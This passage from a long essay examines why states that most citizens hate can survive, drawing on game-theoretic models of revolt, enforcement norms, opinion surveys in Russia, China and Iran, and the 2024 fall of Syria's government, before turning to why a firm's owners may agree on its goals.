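Tullock built on the work of the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued in 1965 that large groups act together only when members receive private rewards or face private punishments. The political scientist Samuel Popkin later found such rewards among Vietnamese peasants under French rule. Religious and communist organisations helped their members deal with lawsuits, officials and rents. But Courtois and colleagues point out that somebody first has to build such an organisation, and its founders face the same free-rider problem without any such rewards.

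*Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion* separates this "first-mover problem" from the problem of getting people to follow. It argues that eighteenth-century merchant sailors devised the round robin, which helped them with both. This was a joint declaration signed in a circle, so that the captain could not tell who had signed first.

Tullock expected dictators to fall mainly to their own officials. A general whose regiment could decide the matter, and who expects a ministry as his reward, has far more reason to act than the clerk. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, finds that Tullock dismissed mass uprisings too quickly, because people sometimes join to express themselves, and more will do so when it seems safe. But he thinks Tullock's conclusion that how badly a state treats its people does not determine how likely they are to revolt still holds.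 If the state became twice as bad, for example, the clerk might give two years' pay to be rid of it, but joining a revolt would still be worth only about two minutes' pay to her.

### How strong a state must be to survive

The revolt game has two equilibria, and we can't tell from the game alone which one to expect. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced a way to choose between equilibria, the *global game*, in which each player sees the relevant facts with a slight error of their own. These errors can leave only one equilibrium. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the method in 1998 to speculators attacking a currency.

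Let θ be the share of citizens who must rebel for the state to fall, and let *c*, a number between 0 and 1, be what a citizen loses by rebelling. A rebel gets 1 − *c* if the state falls and −*c* if it survives, and anyone who obeys gets 0. Each citizen has a very accurate estimate of θ but cannot see anybody else's.

A citizen who thinks the state is about to fall even without a revolt will rebel, whatever she expects others to do. A citizen with a slightly higher estimate of the state's strength knows that many others probably have lower estimates and will rebel, so she rebels too. The same reasoning then applies to someone whose estimate is slightly higher than hers, and so on. At the other extreme, a citizen who thinks the state could survive a revolt by everyone will obey, whatever she expects others to do. One who thinks it is slightly weaker than that cannot count on enough support,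 so she obeys too. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, and citizens rebel if their estimates are below it and obey if they are above it.

To find the cut-off, consider a citizen whose estimate lies exactly on it. She does not know how her estimate ranks among those of other citizens. If she has no other information about the state's strength, she should regard every rank as equally likely. Only people with lower estimates will rebel, so she thinks every share of rebels from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

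The chance that the share reaches θ is therefore 1 − θ. If 70 per cent must rebel, for example, she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that enough people will. Rebelling gives her 1 with probability 1 − θ and always costs her *c*, so on average it is worth

(1 − θ) − *c*.

At the cut-off, she is indifferent between rebelling and obeying, so this equals 0 and θ = 1 − *c*. Because the errors are tiny, nearly everyone rebels if θ is below 1 − *c* and nearly everyone obeys if it is above. The state therefore falls only if θ is at most 1 − *c*.

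When citizens must each give up 0.3 to rebel, a state falls if 70 per cent of the population or fewer can overthrow it. When they must give up 0.8, it falls only if 20 per cent or fewer can. A state that half its population could overthrow would therefore fall in the first case and survive in the second, even if its citizens hated it equally in both.

With 0.8 deducted from each rebel's payoff, every citizen would still gain 0.2 from a revolt that everyone joined. But a citizen who thinks success and failure are equally likely loses 0.3 on average by rebelling. The unanimity failure was one of two possible outcomes in the simple revolt game, but here it is the only equilibrium whenever overthrowing the state takes more than 20 per cent of the population.

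Shadmehr solves a version in which citizens are unsure about the cost of rebelling rather than the strength of the state. With the same reward of 1, he gets the same boundary. But the result depends on citizens having mostly private information. If they all saw the same accurate news about the state, and knew that the others had seen it too, both equilibria could return. A public event may therefore threaten a state more than the same facts passed on in private.

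The borderline citizen's uncertainty also lets us put a number on Tullock's problem. In a country of ten million, she thinks every possible number of rebels is equally likely, so the chance that exactly one more is needed is about one in ten million. If she cares only about herself, she will risk almost nothing. If she values each fellow citizen's gain at a thousandth of her own, their combined gain is worth 10,000 times her own to her. Multiplied by her one in ten million chance of making the difference, that would justify risking up to a thousandth of her own gain. In a country of 100 million, her chance would be ten times smaller but the combined gain ten times larger, so she would risk the same amount.

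In *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö describes the "gunman theory", on which a gunman can make sure that selfish people have no incentive to rebel. He argues that revolution will take place if people care about the common good. In Shadmehr's model, too, concern for others can lead some people to take part even in a large society. However, a citizen who would accept only a sacrifice worth a thousandth of her own freedom might sign a petition but would not storm a barracks. Whether a revolution takes place therefore depends on how much people care about each other and on what the gunman can do to them.

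### Making the state look stronger

If citizens' decisions depend on how strong they think the state is, the state can protect itself by exaggerating its strength. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) adds propaganda to a game of this kind. Citizens know that the state may exaggerate, but they cannot tell a strong state from a weaker one that has exaggerated more. The game still has a single equilibrium.

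In an earlier draft, Edmond (2007) found that propaganda works when the signals citizens receive are sufficiently precise, so better information may not protect people from it. Precise signals agree closely with each other, but they can all be wrong in the same direction. If twelve newspapers print the same figure for the size of the army, readers may trust it a great deal, even though the same ministry supplied it to all twelve.

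Edmond's 2011 working paper separates the quantity of information from its reliability (how hard it is for the state to distort) and finds that the two can have opposite effects on the state's survival. Adding newspapers can help the state if the ministry supplies their figures, while making newspapers more independent can hurt it. A given percentage rise in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same percentage rise in quantity, so a new technology that raised both equally would make the state less likely to survive. The exact ratio comes from the form of the model, and there is no reason to expect it in a real country.

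A later paper, *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022), gives the state's defender more freedom by letting him commit to any policy on what citizens learn. His best policy tells some citizens the truth and others that the state is slightly stronger than it is. Even those who hear the truth cannot be sure it is true, or that enough others will join them.

### Why enforcers obey a state they hate

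So far, this section has treated the penalty for rebelling as a given number. But somebody has to arrest the rebels, and in Bostrom's state the police hate the state too. Hume saw part of this difficulty. He wrote that an Egyptian sultan might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his soldiers like men, by their opinion.

La Boétie argued that tyranny lasts because its servants profit from it. Five or six favourites profit from the tyrant, 600 people profit under them, and 6,000 more profit under the 600. Myerson's captains similarly fought for a ruler as long as they could trust him to pay. But people who profit from a state probably do not hate it, so neither account explains a state that even its enforcers would like to see fall.

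George Akerlof's 1976 paper *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales* offers an explanation. In his model of a caste society, anyone who breaks the rules of caste becomes an outcaste, and so does anyone who deals with an outcaste. Suppose a weaver thinks the rules are absurd and wants to hire a skilled worker whom they exclude. If he hires the worker, his customers will stop buying his cloth. They may find the rules just as absurd, but anyone who kept trading with him would lose customers in turn. People obey the rules and punish those who break them because others would punish them if they didn't.

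The economist Kaushik Basu used a similar idea in 1986 to explain how a landlord can have power over a labourer without using force. Suppose the landlord offers the labourer a job that would leave him worse off by 3 than having no job. The labourer also buys goods from a merchant, and that trade is worth 5 to him. The landlord warns him that if he refuses the job, the merchant will stop serving him, because the landlord would otherwise stop dealing with the merchant. The labourer takes the job, since having both the job and the trade leaves him better off by 2 than having neither. He is still worse off by 3 than if he could trade with the merchant without taking the job, but a stranger who saw only two voluntary bargains would not guess that the landlord had harmed him.

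This works only if the merchant believes that the landlord would give up a useful trading partner over a quarrel with a labourer. If he doubts it, he will keep selling to the labourer, who can then refuse the job. The same applies to a state's officials. A conscript who hopes a strike will succeed may still arrest the strikers if he expects his sergeant to report him for refusing. The sergeant may report him because he expects a captain to punish lenient sergeants, and the captain may fear his colonel. The colonel may answer to a president who also hates the state but fears that his officers would remove him as a traitor if he dissolved it. The state can last without the support of anyone in this chain, as long as each person expects the others to keep enforcing its rules.

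### A hundred people who keep their own prison hot

*Hell is game theory folk theorems*, a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, takes this to an extreme. A hundred prisoners each have a dial they can set anywhere from 30 to 100 degrees Celsius. Every ten seconds they set their dials again, and the prison's temperature becomes the average of their choices. They cannot die. They all want the prison to be as cool as possible, yet they all choose 99 when they could all choose 30.

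The prisoners follow a norm that is usually 99 but rises to 100 for the next round if anyone sets a dial below the norm. Suppose one prisoner turns her dial down from 99 to 30. The average falls by 69/100, or 0.69 degrees, for one round. Everyone then chooses 100, so the next round is one degree hotter than it would have been. She gains 0.69 and loses 1, so if she cares nearly as much about the next round as about this one, she leaves her dial at 99. If she keeps her dial at 30 permanently while the others stay at 100, the temperature will be 99.3, which is still worse than 99.

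Many readers could not see why the others would punish someone for cooling them down. They would do so because refusing to punish also breaks the rule. In a round at 100, a prisoner who chooses 30 lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees but causes another round at 100 instead of 99, so she again loses more than she gains. If each prisoner expects the others to follow the rule, each does best by following it too, even when one of them has just broken it. One reader compared this to honour killings, which some parents may commit partly because they expect punishment if they do not.

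The prison behaves as if it wanted to be hot. When someone turns a dial down, the temperature rises in the next round, and when she gives in, it returns to 99. An observer who didn't know the rule could predict this by assuming that the prison aimed to stay hot and punished anyone who interfered. The prison therefore passes something like Dennett's test, although all its members want it to be cooler. Buchanan and Shepsle could still rightly insist that no common will causes the heat. But an organisation can have an effective will that none of its members shares, because their expectations of each other are enough to produce it.

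However, the prisoners' willingness to punish is hard to observe. Another reader noticed that a prisoner who chose 99 but had privately decided never to punish anyone would do exactly as well as the rest, as long as nobody rebelled. More and more prisoners could make this decision while the prison looked as stable as ever, and the first rebel might then find that hardly anyone punished her.

### What happens when people rebel together

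In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their conduct alone, but a group may gain by changing together. If two prisoners turn their dials down to 30 and leave them there, even the harshest response from the others heats the prison to only 98.6 degrees, which is cooler than the original 99. The norm of 99 is therefore not a *strong Nash equilibrium*, the game theorists' term for a pattern that no group can gain by abandoning together.

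Even one stubborn prisoner may be enough to break the norm. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to the dialogue, points out that if someone chooses 30 for ever, the norm stays at 100 for ever. The others then can't be punished any further, because the rule allows no temperature above 100. Each of them can make the prison cooler by choosing 30 too, so the norm soon collapses.

The reply suggests a more durable prison, where the norm is lower and rises by one degree for each person who disobeyed in the previous round, up to a maximum of 100. The table compares a norm that starts at 89 with the original norm of 99, assuming everyone else keeps following the rule.

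| Prisoners who choose 30 for good | Temperature if the norm starts at 99 | Temperature if the norm starts at 89 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 89.0 |
| 1 | 99.3 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 89.8 |
| 11 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| 16 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

Two prisoners can benefit from breaking the norm of 99 together, but it takes 16 to benefit from breaking the norm of 89. The milder norm is more stable because the temperature has more room to rise as punishment. However, once 11 prisoners have rebelled for good, the norm has reached 100 and cannot rise further, so the others can join them without being punished. Until the others joined, those 11 would have to endure 92.3 degrees and hope that the others understood what they were doing.

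Akerlof recognised the same weakness in his caste society. If enough people who disliked the rules traded with each other, they could ignore everyone else's boycott. How long the rules last therefore depends partly on how large this group has to be. A few people who need only each other's goods could break the rules at once, but a weaver who needs farmers, carters and dyers would first have to persuade enough of them to join.

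A hated state must therefore stop such groups from forming. *Will tech help totalitarians?* (Hanson, 2021) lists some ways to do this. A totalitarian government can control schools and news media, hide many spies among the population, and pack people so closely together that many others hear whatever anyone says. It can watch the officials who run this system even more closely, because they are best placed to organise a revolt.

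A small number of informers can make it hard to organise against a state. Suppose one person in 20 is an informer and an organiser cannot tell which. If she needs only one ally, she has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding an informer. If she needs 15, the chance falls to about 46 per cent, and if she needs 99, it is less than 1 per cent. The people she approaches also have reason to suspect that she is an informer testing them. The informers may hate the state as much as she does, but each has to consider that another informer may be present.

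The coalition objection is therefore strong against the prison in the dialogue, where all the prisoners want exactly the same thing and two allies are enough. It is weaker against a large state whose citizens cannot safely find out who would join them. Even citizens who all want the state gone may disagree about what should replace it, so they may not want the same revolt to succeed.

### Too many possible outcomes

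The *folk theorems* in the dialogue's title are results about games that people repeat indefinitely. They are called that because game theorists knew the basic result well before anyone published it. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player does better than they could guarantee for themselves if everyone else tried to hurt them. A prisoner can always keep the temperature no higher than 99.3 degrees by choosing 30, so the prisoners could settle on any average between 30 and 99.3. They could just as well have a norm of 30 and punish anyone who chose more.

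Several readers therefore objected that the example predicts nothing. Nothing in it explains why the prisoners would ever have agreed to a norm of 99, and people who want the same thing and can talk to each other would probably settle on 30. This is a good objection to treating the prison as a forecast. The example proves only that it is possible for people to keep up an arrangement they all hate without any of them acting against their own interests.

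The global game seems to do better, since it has only one equilibrium, but it takes the cost of rebelling as given. That cost depends on the police, who face a coordination problem of their own. If officers expect each other to carry out orders, the cost may be 0.8, and a state that half its citizens could overthrow will survive. If the officers begin to doubt each other, the cost may drop to 0.3, and the same state will fall even if nobody hates it any more than before.

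## Do states that nearly everyone hates exist, and why do they fall?

Researchers can assume in a model of revolt that citizens hate the state, but in a real country they have to find out, and people who fear the police may claim to support a government they want to see fall. The economist Timur Kuran called this *preference falsification*, which means publicly misstating one's preferences under social or political pressure. If enough people do it, a hated government will look popular. But anyone who dislikes a government that is actually popular can use the same idea to dismiss every poll, so researchers have tried to measure how common preference falsification is.

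### Asking people who are afraid to answer

The usual tool is the *list experiment*, which lets people express an opinion without stating it. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used it in Russia in early 2015. They divided about 1,600 people at random into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians and said how many they supported, but not which. The other group did the same with Vladimir Putin added to the list. In January, the first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second supported 1.92. Chance aside, the groups differed only in whether Putin was on the list, so the difference of 0.81 means that about 81 per cent supported him. When asked directly, 86 per cent said they did.

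The list does not hide the views of someone who supports none of the four politicians, because an answer of zero reveals that she does not support Putin, so she may say "one" to be safe. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2015), a memo on the same data, works out the worst case, in which everybody who answered "one" meant "none". Putin's support would then drop to 47 or 44 per cent, depending on the list. This case is hard to believe, since it requires that nobody in the country supported only Putin among the politicians on the list.

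An error in the other direction mattered more. People tend to undercount when a list is longer, which makes the extra name look less popular than it is. To check for this, the researchers ran the same experiment with Fidel Castro as the extra name, since Russians had no reason to fear the police over their opinion of him. Castro's support was 60 per cent when they asked directly and 51 per cent in the list experiment. That gap was about as large as Putin's, so they concluded that Putin's popularity was mostly genuine.

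The check proved useful when Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the work between 2020 and 2022 for *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). During that period, the state jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and invaded Ukraine.

| | Support when asked directly | Support in the list experiment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
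| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% or 48% | 23 or 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |

Support for Castro and Brezhnev was also lower in the lists than in direct questions, by nearly as much as support for Putin. Fear is an unlikely explanation because both men were dead, so Putin's gap doesn't show that a fifth of Russians were lying about him. Navalny's figures hardly changed between the two methods, though fear should have lowered his support in direct questions, since he was the one it was dangerous to support. Frye and colleagues think it more likely that the lists understate support, but they don't claim to have settled the question. Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's in June 2022 leaves seven points, which samples of this size can't distinguish from zero.

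The political scientists Carter, Carter and Schick found a larger gap in China. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, with quotas to match the census on age, sex, income and province. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex 2025) reports that about 95 per cent expressed support for Xi Jinping when asked directly, but only 65 to 70 per cent did in the list experiment. Of the people who said openly that they would not protest, 8 per cent gave fear as the reason, while in the list experiment nearly 40 per cent of all respondents did.

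Undercounting as bad as Russia's would account for most of the drop in Xi's support. But it can't explain the rise in admitted fear, because undercounting lowers every estimate. Careless answers could both lower the figure for support and raise the one for fear. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5, so random answers pull every estimate towards 50 per cent. But more than 60 per cent of respondents would have to answer at random to bring support down from 95 per cent to 67, so some of the fear is probably real.

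Truex has other doubts about such studies. Online samples contain too many young, urban and educated people, some of whom answer surveys for a living. He has never seen a survey that adequately covered Tibetans or Uyghurs, and weighting can't make up for people who are missing altogether. He concludes that support for the Communist Party is inflated but broad. Carter and colleagues call their own estimates of support upper bounds, because people may not trust any online survey to be private. Even so, just over half of their respondents agreed in the list experiment that China's system of government was best, which suggests that far from everyone hates the state.

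These majorities are consistent with *Informational Autocrats* (2019), in which the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern autocrats rule by being popular. Such a ruler persuades the public that he governs well and has to silence only the better-informed minority who know otherwise, by censoring some and buying off the rest. Guriev and Treisman show that recent autocracies have killed fewer political opponents than earlier ones and tried harder to hide the repression they still use. They also find that educated elites think less of these rulers than the general public does.

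On this account, people sincerely approve of the ruler, but partly because he hides information from them. A list experiment can show whether they mean what they say, but not what they would think if the newspapers were free. The account also doesn't cover every autocracy, since some governments stay in power by force, such as shooting protesters in the street, rather than by being popular.

### Two opposite pictures of Iran

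Iran is a better candidate for a state that most of its people hate, but pollsters disagree almost completely about whether they do. After protests broke out in September 2022, the Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation in the Netherlands, asked about 158,000 people in the country whether they wanted an Islamic republic. According to Utrecht University's *Support for protests in Iran significant*, 81 per cent said no and 15 per cent yes. In 2024, the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland asked Iranians whether another form of government should replace the Islamic Republic. *Do Iranians Overwhelmingly Oppose the Regime?*, an opinion piece critical of GAMAAN, reports that 80 per cent disagreed.

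GAMAAN sends its questionnaire through the software that Iranians use to get round internet censorship, so respondents can stay anonymous. CISSM instead telephones about 1,000 randomly chosen households.

*Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) analyses 31,450 answers to GAMAAN's latest survey, from June 2026. About 47 per cent wanted regime change as a precondition for any improvement, and another 23 per cent wanted a transition away from the Islamic Republic. About 10 per cent wanted gradual reform within the system, and 9 per cent supported the principles of the revolution and the supreme leader. The rest chose none of these.

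The respondents were 77 per cent male, 95 per cent urban and 68 per cent university-educated, compared with 52, 80 and 26 per cent of literate Iranians aged 15 and over. Maleki corrects for this by weighting, which makes each villager's answers count about five times as much as each city-dweller's. The weighting reduces precision, so the 31,450 answers provide about as much information as 6,211 would in an ideal sample. The larger problem is that a villager who installs software to read forbidden websites may dislike the government more than her neighbour who doesn't, and weighting by age, sex or education cannot correct for that.

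GAMAAN's researchers reply that nearly everyone has such software, and in ThePrint they put the share at 90 per cent of Iranian internet users by 2025. Maleki's report cites figures showing that 85 per cent of Iranians are online and 84 per cent of those use the software, which is about 71 per cent of the population. If 70 per cent of these users wanted the Islamic Republic gone and everyone else in the country were content with it, about half of all Iranians would still want it gone. But this assumes that the users who chose to answer represent the other users, which nobody has shown.

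People who answer CISSM's telephone surveys may be afraid to speak honestly, because the caller knows their number. In response, CISSM's *Methodological Note* (2026) reports that in three surveys in 2019, at least 94 per cent of respondents gave at least one answer that flatly contradicted the government. So respondents were not just reciting official views. But someone willing to complain to a caller about the economy may still not dare to say that the Islamic Republic should go. CISSM also found that mobile phone users gave much the same answers as people with landlines, and that Gallup's results were within four points of its own. Gallup uses similar methods, though, so any fear would distort both sets of results.

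The two sides could interpret the same evidence differently. In 2020, 69 per cent of Iranians interviewed face to face for the World Values Survey said religion was very important in their lives. Only 22 per cent of Maleki's respondents said so in 2026, although the two groups gave similar answers about family, friends and work. GAMAAN attributes the difference to people lying to interviewers about religion. It could equally be that devout Iranians don't answer GAMAAN's surveys, or that six years of upheaval have changed some minds. Anonymity also doesn't remove all fear, since a quarter of Maleki's respondents preferred not to say whether they had joined the protests of January 2026.

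Neither method can give a trustworthy percentage. Their shared result, that many people in Iran want the regime gone and some want to keep it, is more reliable.

### How one protester becomes nine

If people hide their opinions, a small event can make a government collapse. Kuran (1991) explains how in *Now Out of Never*, an article about the fall of communism in eastern Europe. He gives each person a *threshold*, the share of society that must already oppose the government in public before that person will join in. Someone's threshold is lower the more she hates the government and the less she minds the risk. He then imagines a society of ten people:

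| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (%) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

Person 1, who makes up 10 per cent of society, protests whatever anyone else does. Nobody else will join until 20 per cent are protesting, so she protests alone.

Now suppose that an official is rude to person 2 and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins, and the protesters make up 20 per cent. That is enough for person 3 to join, which raises the share to 30 per cent and brings in person 4, and so on up to person 9. Only person 10 stays at home, so one official's rudeness has increased the number of protesters from one to nine.

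Kuran then raises person 3's threshold from 20 to 30. Person 2 still joins, but the protest stops at two people. An observer who knew only the average level of discontent in each society could hardly tell the two apart. To predict the revolution, the observer would need to know every threshold, but people who conceal their opinions don't reveal their thresholds either, and may not know them themselves.

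East Germany in 1989 looked much like this. A few thousand people marched through Leipzig on 25 September, about 70,000 marched on 9 October, and by early November the crowds had grown to several hundred thousand. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. In a poll Kuran cites from a few months later, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1994) gave a different account of why the size of these marches mattered. In her model, turnout gives people information about how bad the government is. Suppose everyone in Leipzig knows that 5,000 committed opponents will march every Monday whatever happens. If 5,000 people march, nobody learns anything. If 70,000 do, then 65,000 people with no record of opposition must have had experiences bad enough to bring them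 out, and a bystander may conclude that her own troubles weren't just bad luck. A lower turnout than people expected has the opposite effect and can end a movement. This helps explain why the Leipzig marches shrank as well as grew, which Kuran's simple example leaves out. Lohmann counted five separate cycles of protest between 1989 and 1991.

Neither account shows that citizens brought down the government unaided. Soviet troops had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but in 1989 they stayed in their barracks. Armed police were waiting in Leipzig on 9 October, but local officials let the march pass. Hungary had also opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans were leaving through it. These events made protest safer or the state weaker, and would have lowered people's thresholds for joining across the country at once.

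That makes the usual objection to Kuran hard to dismiss. We infer people's thresholds from what they did, and any sequence of events will fit some set of thresholds. If a protest spreads, we conclude that the thresholds were close together, and if it dies out, that there was a gap. Kuran replies that his theory predicts revolutions will keep surprising everyone as long as people hide what they want, so a theory that reliably forecast their dates would prove him wrong.

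This is a real prediction but a weak one, because revolutions would also surprise people if nobody could foresee what Moscow would do. The theory has stronger support where researchers can observe thresholds directly, as economists have done in the laboratory. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler had groups of people choose repeatedly between two options. Players lost money when their choices did not match other people's. The payments at first favoured one option, which became the norm, and then gradually shifted in favour of the other. Because the experimenters had set the payments, they could calculate in advance which groups should switch, and their predictions were right 96 per cent of the time.

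Many groups stayed with the old option after it had become worse for them. This happened even when the players chose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. This experiment is about as close as any has come to the prison whose inmates keep it hot, though the players lost only a little money and had no police to fear. Making the benefits of change common knowledge helped most groups switch to the new option.

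### Do larger crowds attract people?

If revolt is a coordination problem, a government should worry less about citizens complaining than about citizens seeing each other gather. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found something like this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. Posts that criticised the government were not much more likely to disappear than posts that praised it. The censors concentrated on subjects that might bring people together outside the state's control. For instance, after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed posts about it even though the subject was hardly political.

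Posts on such subjects disappeared whether they supported the government or opposed it. The researchers confirmed the pattern with an experiment in 2014. They wrote posts, submitted them at random to 100 sites and checked which were censored. They also set up a social media site in China and learned from the software company's staff how to censor it.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) objected that some of the criticism the censors had allowed was a response to official requests for comment, so it is weak evidence of how they treat uninvited criticism. Censors might also tolerate complaints in a country with no risk of revolt, because the leadership can use them to identify incompetent local officials. Still, a state that faced only free-riders would have little reason to hide news of a gathering.

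Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang (2019) ran an experiment around Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. They asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to march and how many others would, and paid them for accurate guesses. The day before the march, the researchers told a random selection of the students how many of their fellow students actually planned to go. Afterwards they asked who had gone. Students who learned that more people planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go, while those who learned that fewer did became more likely to go.

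This is better evidence about individual motives than any study of censorship, because students received the information at random. But the march was legal, peaceful and held every year. A student who stayed at home could be fairly sure that it would go ahead without her, and a student who went did not need a large crowd to protect her from being shot. In Leipzig on 9 October, people thought the police might shoot, and each additional marcher made the others safer. The Chinese censors and the Hong Kong students may therefore both have judged their own situations correctly.

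### Why Syria's government fell and Iran's did not

Two recent cases help separate the roles that citizens, soldiers and foreign powers play in a regime's fall. The Assad family had ruled Syria for 54 years, the last 13 through a civil war. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days, then Hama, then Homs. On 8 December they entered Damascus and Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow.

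In Iran, protests over prices began on 28 December 2025 and soon turned against the regime. A quarter of Maleki's respondents said they had taken part, which he converts to about 14 million people, though that could include people who joined for only a few minutes. The state killed thousands of protesters. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel began a 39-day war in which they killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Donald Trump told Iranians to "take over your government" (Responsible Statecraft, *Trump's regime change fantasies never stood a chance*), but they did not.

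| | Syria, late 2024 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Little mass protest before the offensive, and few people defended the state | Nationwide protests |
| Soldiers and police | Many units abandoned their posts | No decisive split |
| Foreign powers | The state's allies gave it far less help than before, and Turkey backed some of the rebels | The United States and Israel attacked the state |
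| Ruler | Fled | Killed, and his son succeeded him |
| Regime | Fell in under two weeks | Still in power in November 2026 |

Popular hatred can't explain why Assad fell in Syria when he did. Many Syrians had wanted him gone since 2011, and there is no sign that many more did in the last week of November 2024. But his foreign support had weakened. Russian aircraft, Iranian officers and fighters from the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had rescued him in the previous decade. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Assad's soldiers, many of them underpaid conscripts, could see this. He announced a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers when the rebels were already approaching Hama. Like Myerson's captains, these soldiers had little reason to value a promise of future pay from a ruler who might not be there to keep it. After Aleppo fell, each soldier further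 south also had reason to think that the men beside him would run, and that he would be foolish to be the last to leave.

The Iranian forces had more to lose and less reason to expect each other to desert. The Revolutionary Guard, the corps that protects the regime, also has large interests in oil, arms and smuggling, according to Deccan Herald's *Iran 2026 Protests*. The same report, from January, found no serious defections to the opposition, which was divided. In October, *How is the Iranian regime still standing?* (Ali, 2026) still attributed the regime's survival partly to the unity of its security forces. In November, *The Battle for the Street* (Hakamian, 2026), published by an exiled opposition group, reported that the regime had kept up a visible presence in the streets for more than 260 nights in a row. Both articles appeared in outlets hostile to the regime, so neither writer had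 any reason to exaggerate its staying power.

Ali also notes that the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not appeared in public or released a recording since he took office. If so, the state has fought a war and negotiated its end under a ruler the public has not seen or heard. That is some evidence against the idea that a state wants what its ruler wants, though he may be giving orders in private.

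Foreign military support had kept the Syrian state in power, and the state fell when its allies could no longer send enough. In Iran, by contrast, foreign forces attacked the state from the air. Bombing can kill a leader but can't occupy a police station, and it may have made some people less willing to revolt. In Maleki's survey, 42 per cent called the attack military aggression against Iran, while 40 per cent saw it as a kind of humanitarian intervention.

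Soldiers' loyalty seems to matter more than the number of people who hate the state, since Iran's government survived huge protests and Syria's fell without them. But loyalty, like Kuran's thresholds, is hard to know in advance. We know that Iran's forces were loyal because they stayed, and in early November 2024 few observers were saying that Assad's forces would not stay.

### The people who are content

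None of these states was hated by everyone. The best measurement comes from East Germany, where people voted freely in March 1990, four months after the Wall opened. The renamed ruling party won about 16 per cent of the vote. Some of its voters may have feared unification or liked the new leaders, but the secret police were gone, so few can have voted for it out of fear of punishment.

Even the survey least favourable to Iran's rulers shows a similar minority of supporters. Some 13 per cent of Maleki's respondents preferred an Islamic republic to any alternative, 14 per cent approved of how the regime had handled the January protests, and 24 per cent were sad that Khamenei had been killed. Of the 9 per cent who supported the revolution's principles, 85 per cent approved of the crackdown. That 9 per cent would amount to about five million people, from whom a state can recruit many policemen,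 so it does not need a chain of officers who all secretly hate it and obey only because they fear each other.

Other results are closer to what we would expect in a state that nearly everyone hates. About 80 per cent thought the crackdown was wrong, including nearly half of those who wanted only gradual reform within the system. Some 60 per cent were pleased that the war had weakened the regime. Fear of other enforcers may well keep some Iranian conscripts in line, as it probably kept some Syrian ones until December 2024, but nobody has been able to survey them safely. Syrian soldiers ran away, which shows that they would not die for Assad but doesn't prove that they hated him.

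A person may also detest the government and still prefer it to whatever she expects to replace it. In March 2025, after Assad loyalists attacked the new Syrian government's forces, fighters killed more than a thousand people on the coast, most of them civilians from the Alawite minority to which the Assads belong. An Alawite who hated Assad would have been right to fear his fall. In Iran, 34 per cent of Maleki's respondents wanted a monarchy and 28 per cent wanted a republic without the clergy. If enough republicans would rather keep the clerics than bring back a shah, and enough monarchists would rather keep them than have a republic, most of the country can hate the regime even though no alternative has majority support over it.

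## Do firms pursue ends that their owners and staff do not share?

Firms should be less likely than states to pursue ends that nobody in them shares, because people who object to a firm can leave more easily. A shareholder who dislikes an oil company can sell her shares and an engineer who dislikes it can look for another job, but an Iranian who hates the Islamic Republic cannot easily stop being its subject. Economists also reach this conclusion by a more exact argument, that under certain conditions all of a firm's owners want it to be worth as much money as possible, however much their tastes differ.

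### Why owners with different tastes can agree

Suppose two sisters each own half of an orchard company. It can pay out $200 now, or spend the money on replanting and pay out $240 next year. One sister wants to spend her money now and the other is saving for retirement, but if anyone can borrow or lend at 10 per cent, both will vote to replant. Replanting gives each sister $120 next year. The impatient one can borrow about $109 against that today, which is more than the $100 she would get from an immediate payout. The patient one would have only $110 next year if she took the $100 now and lent it.

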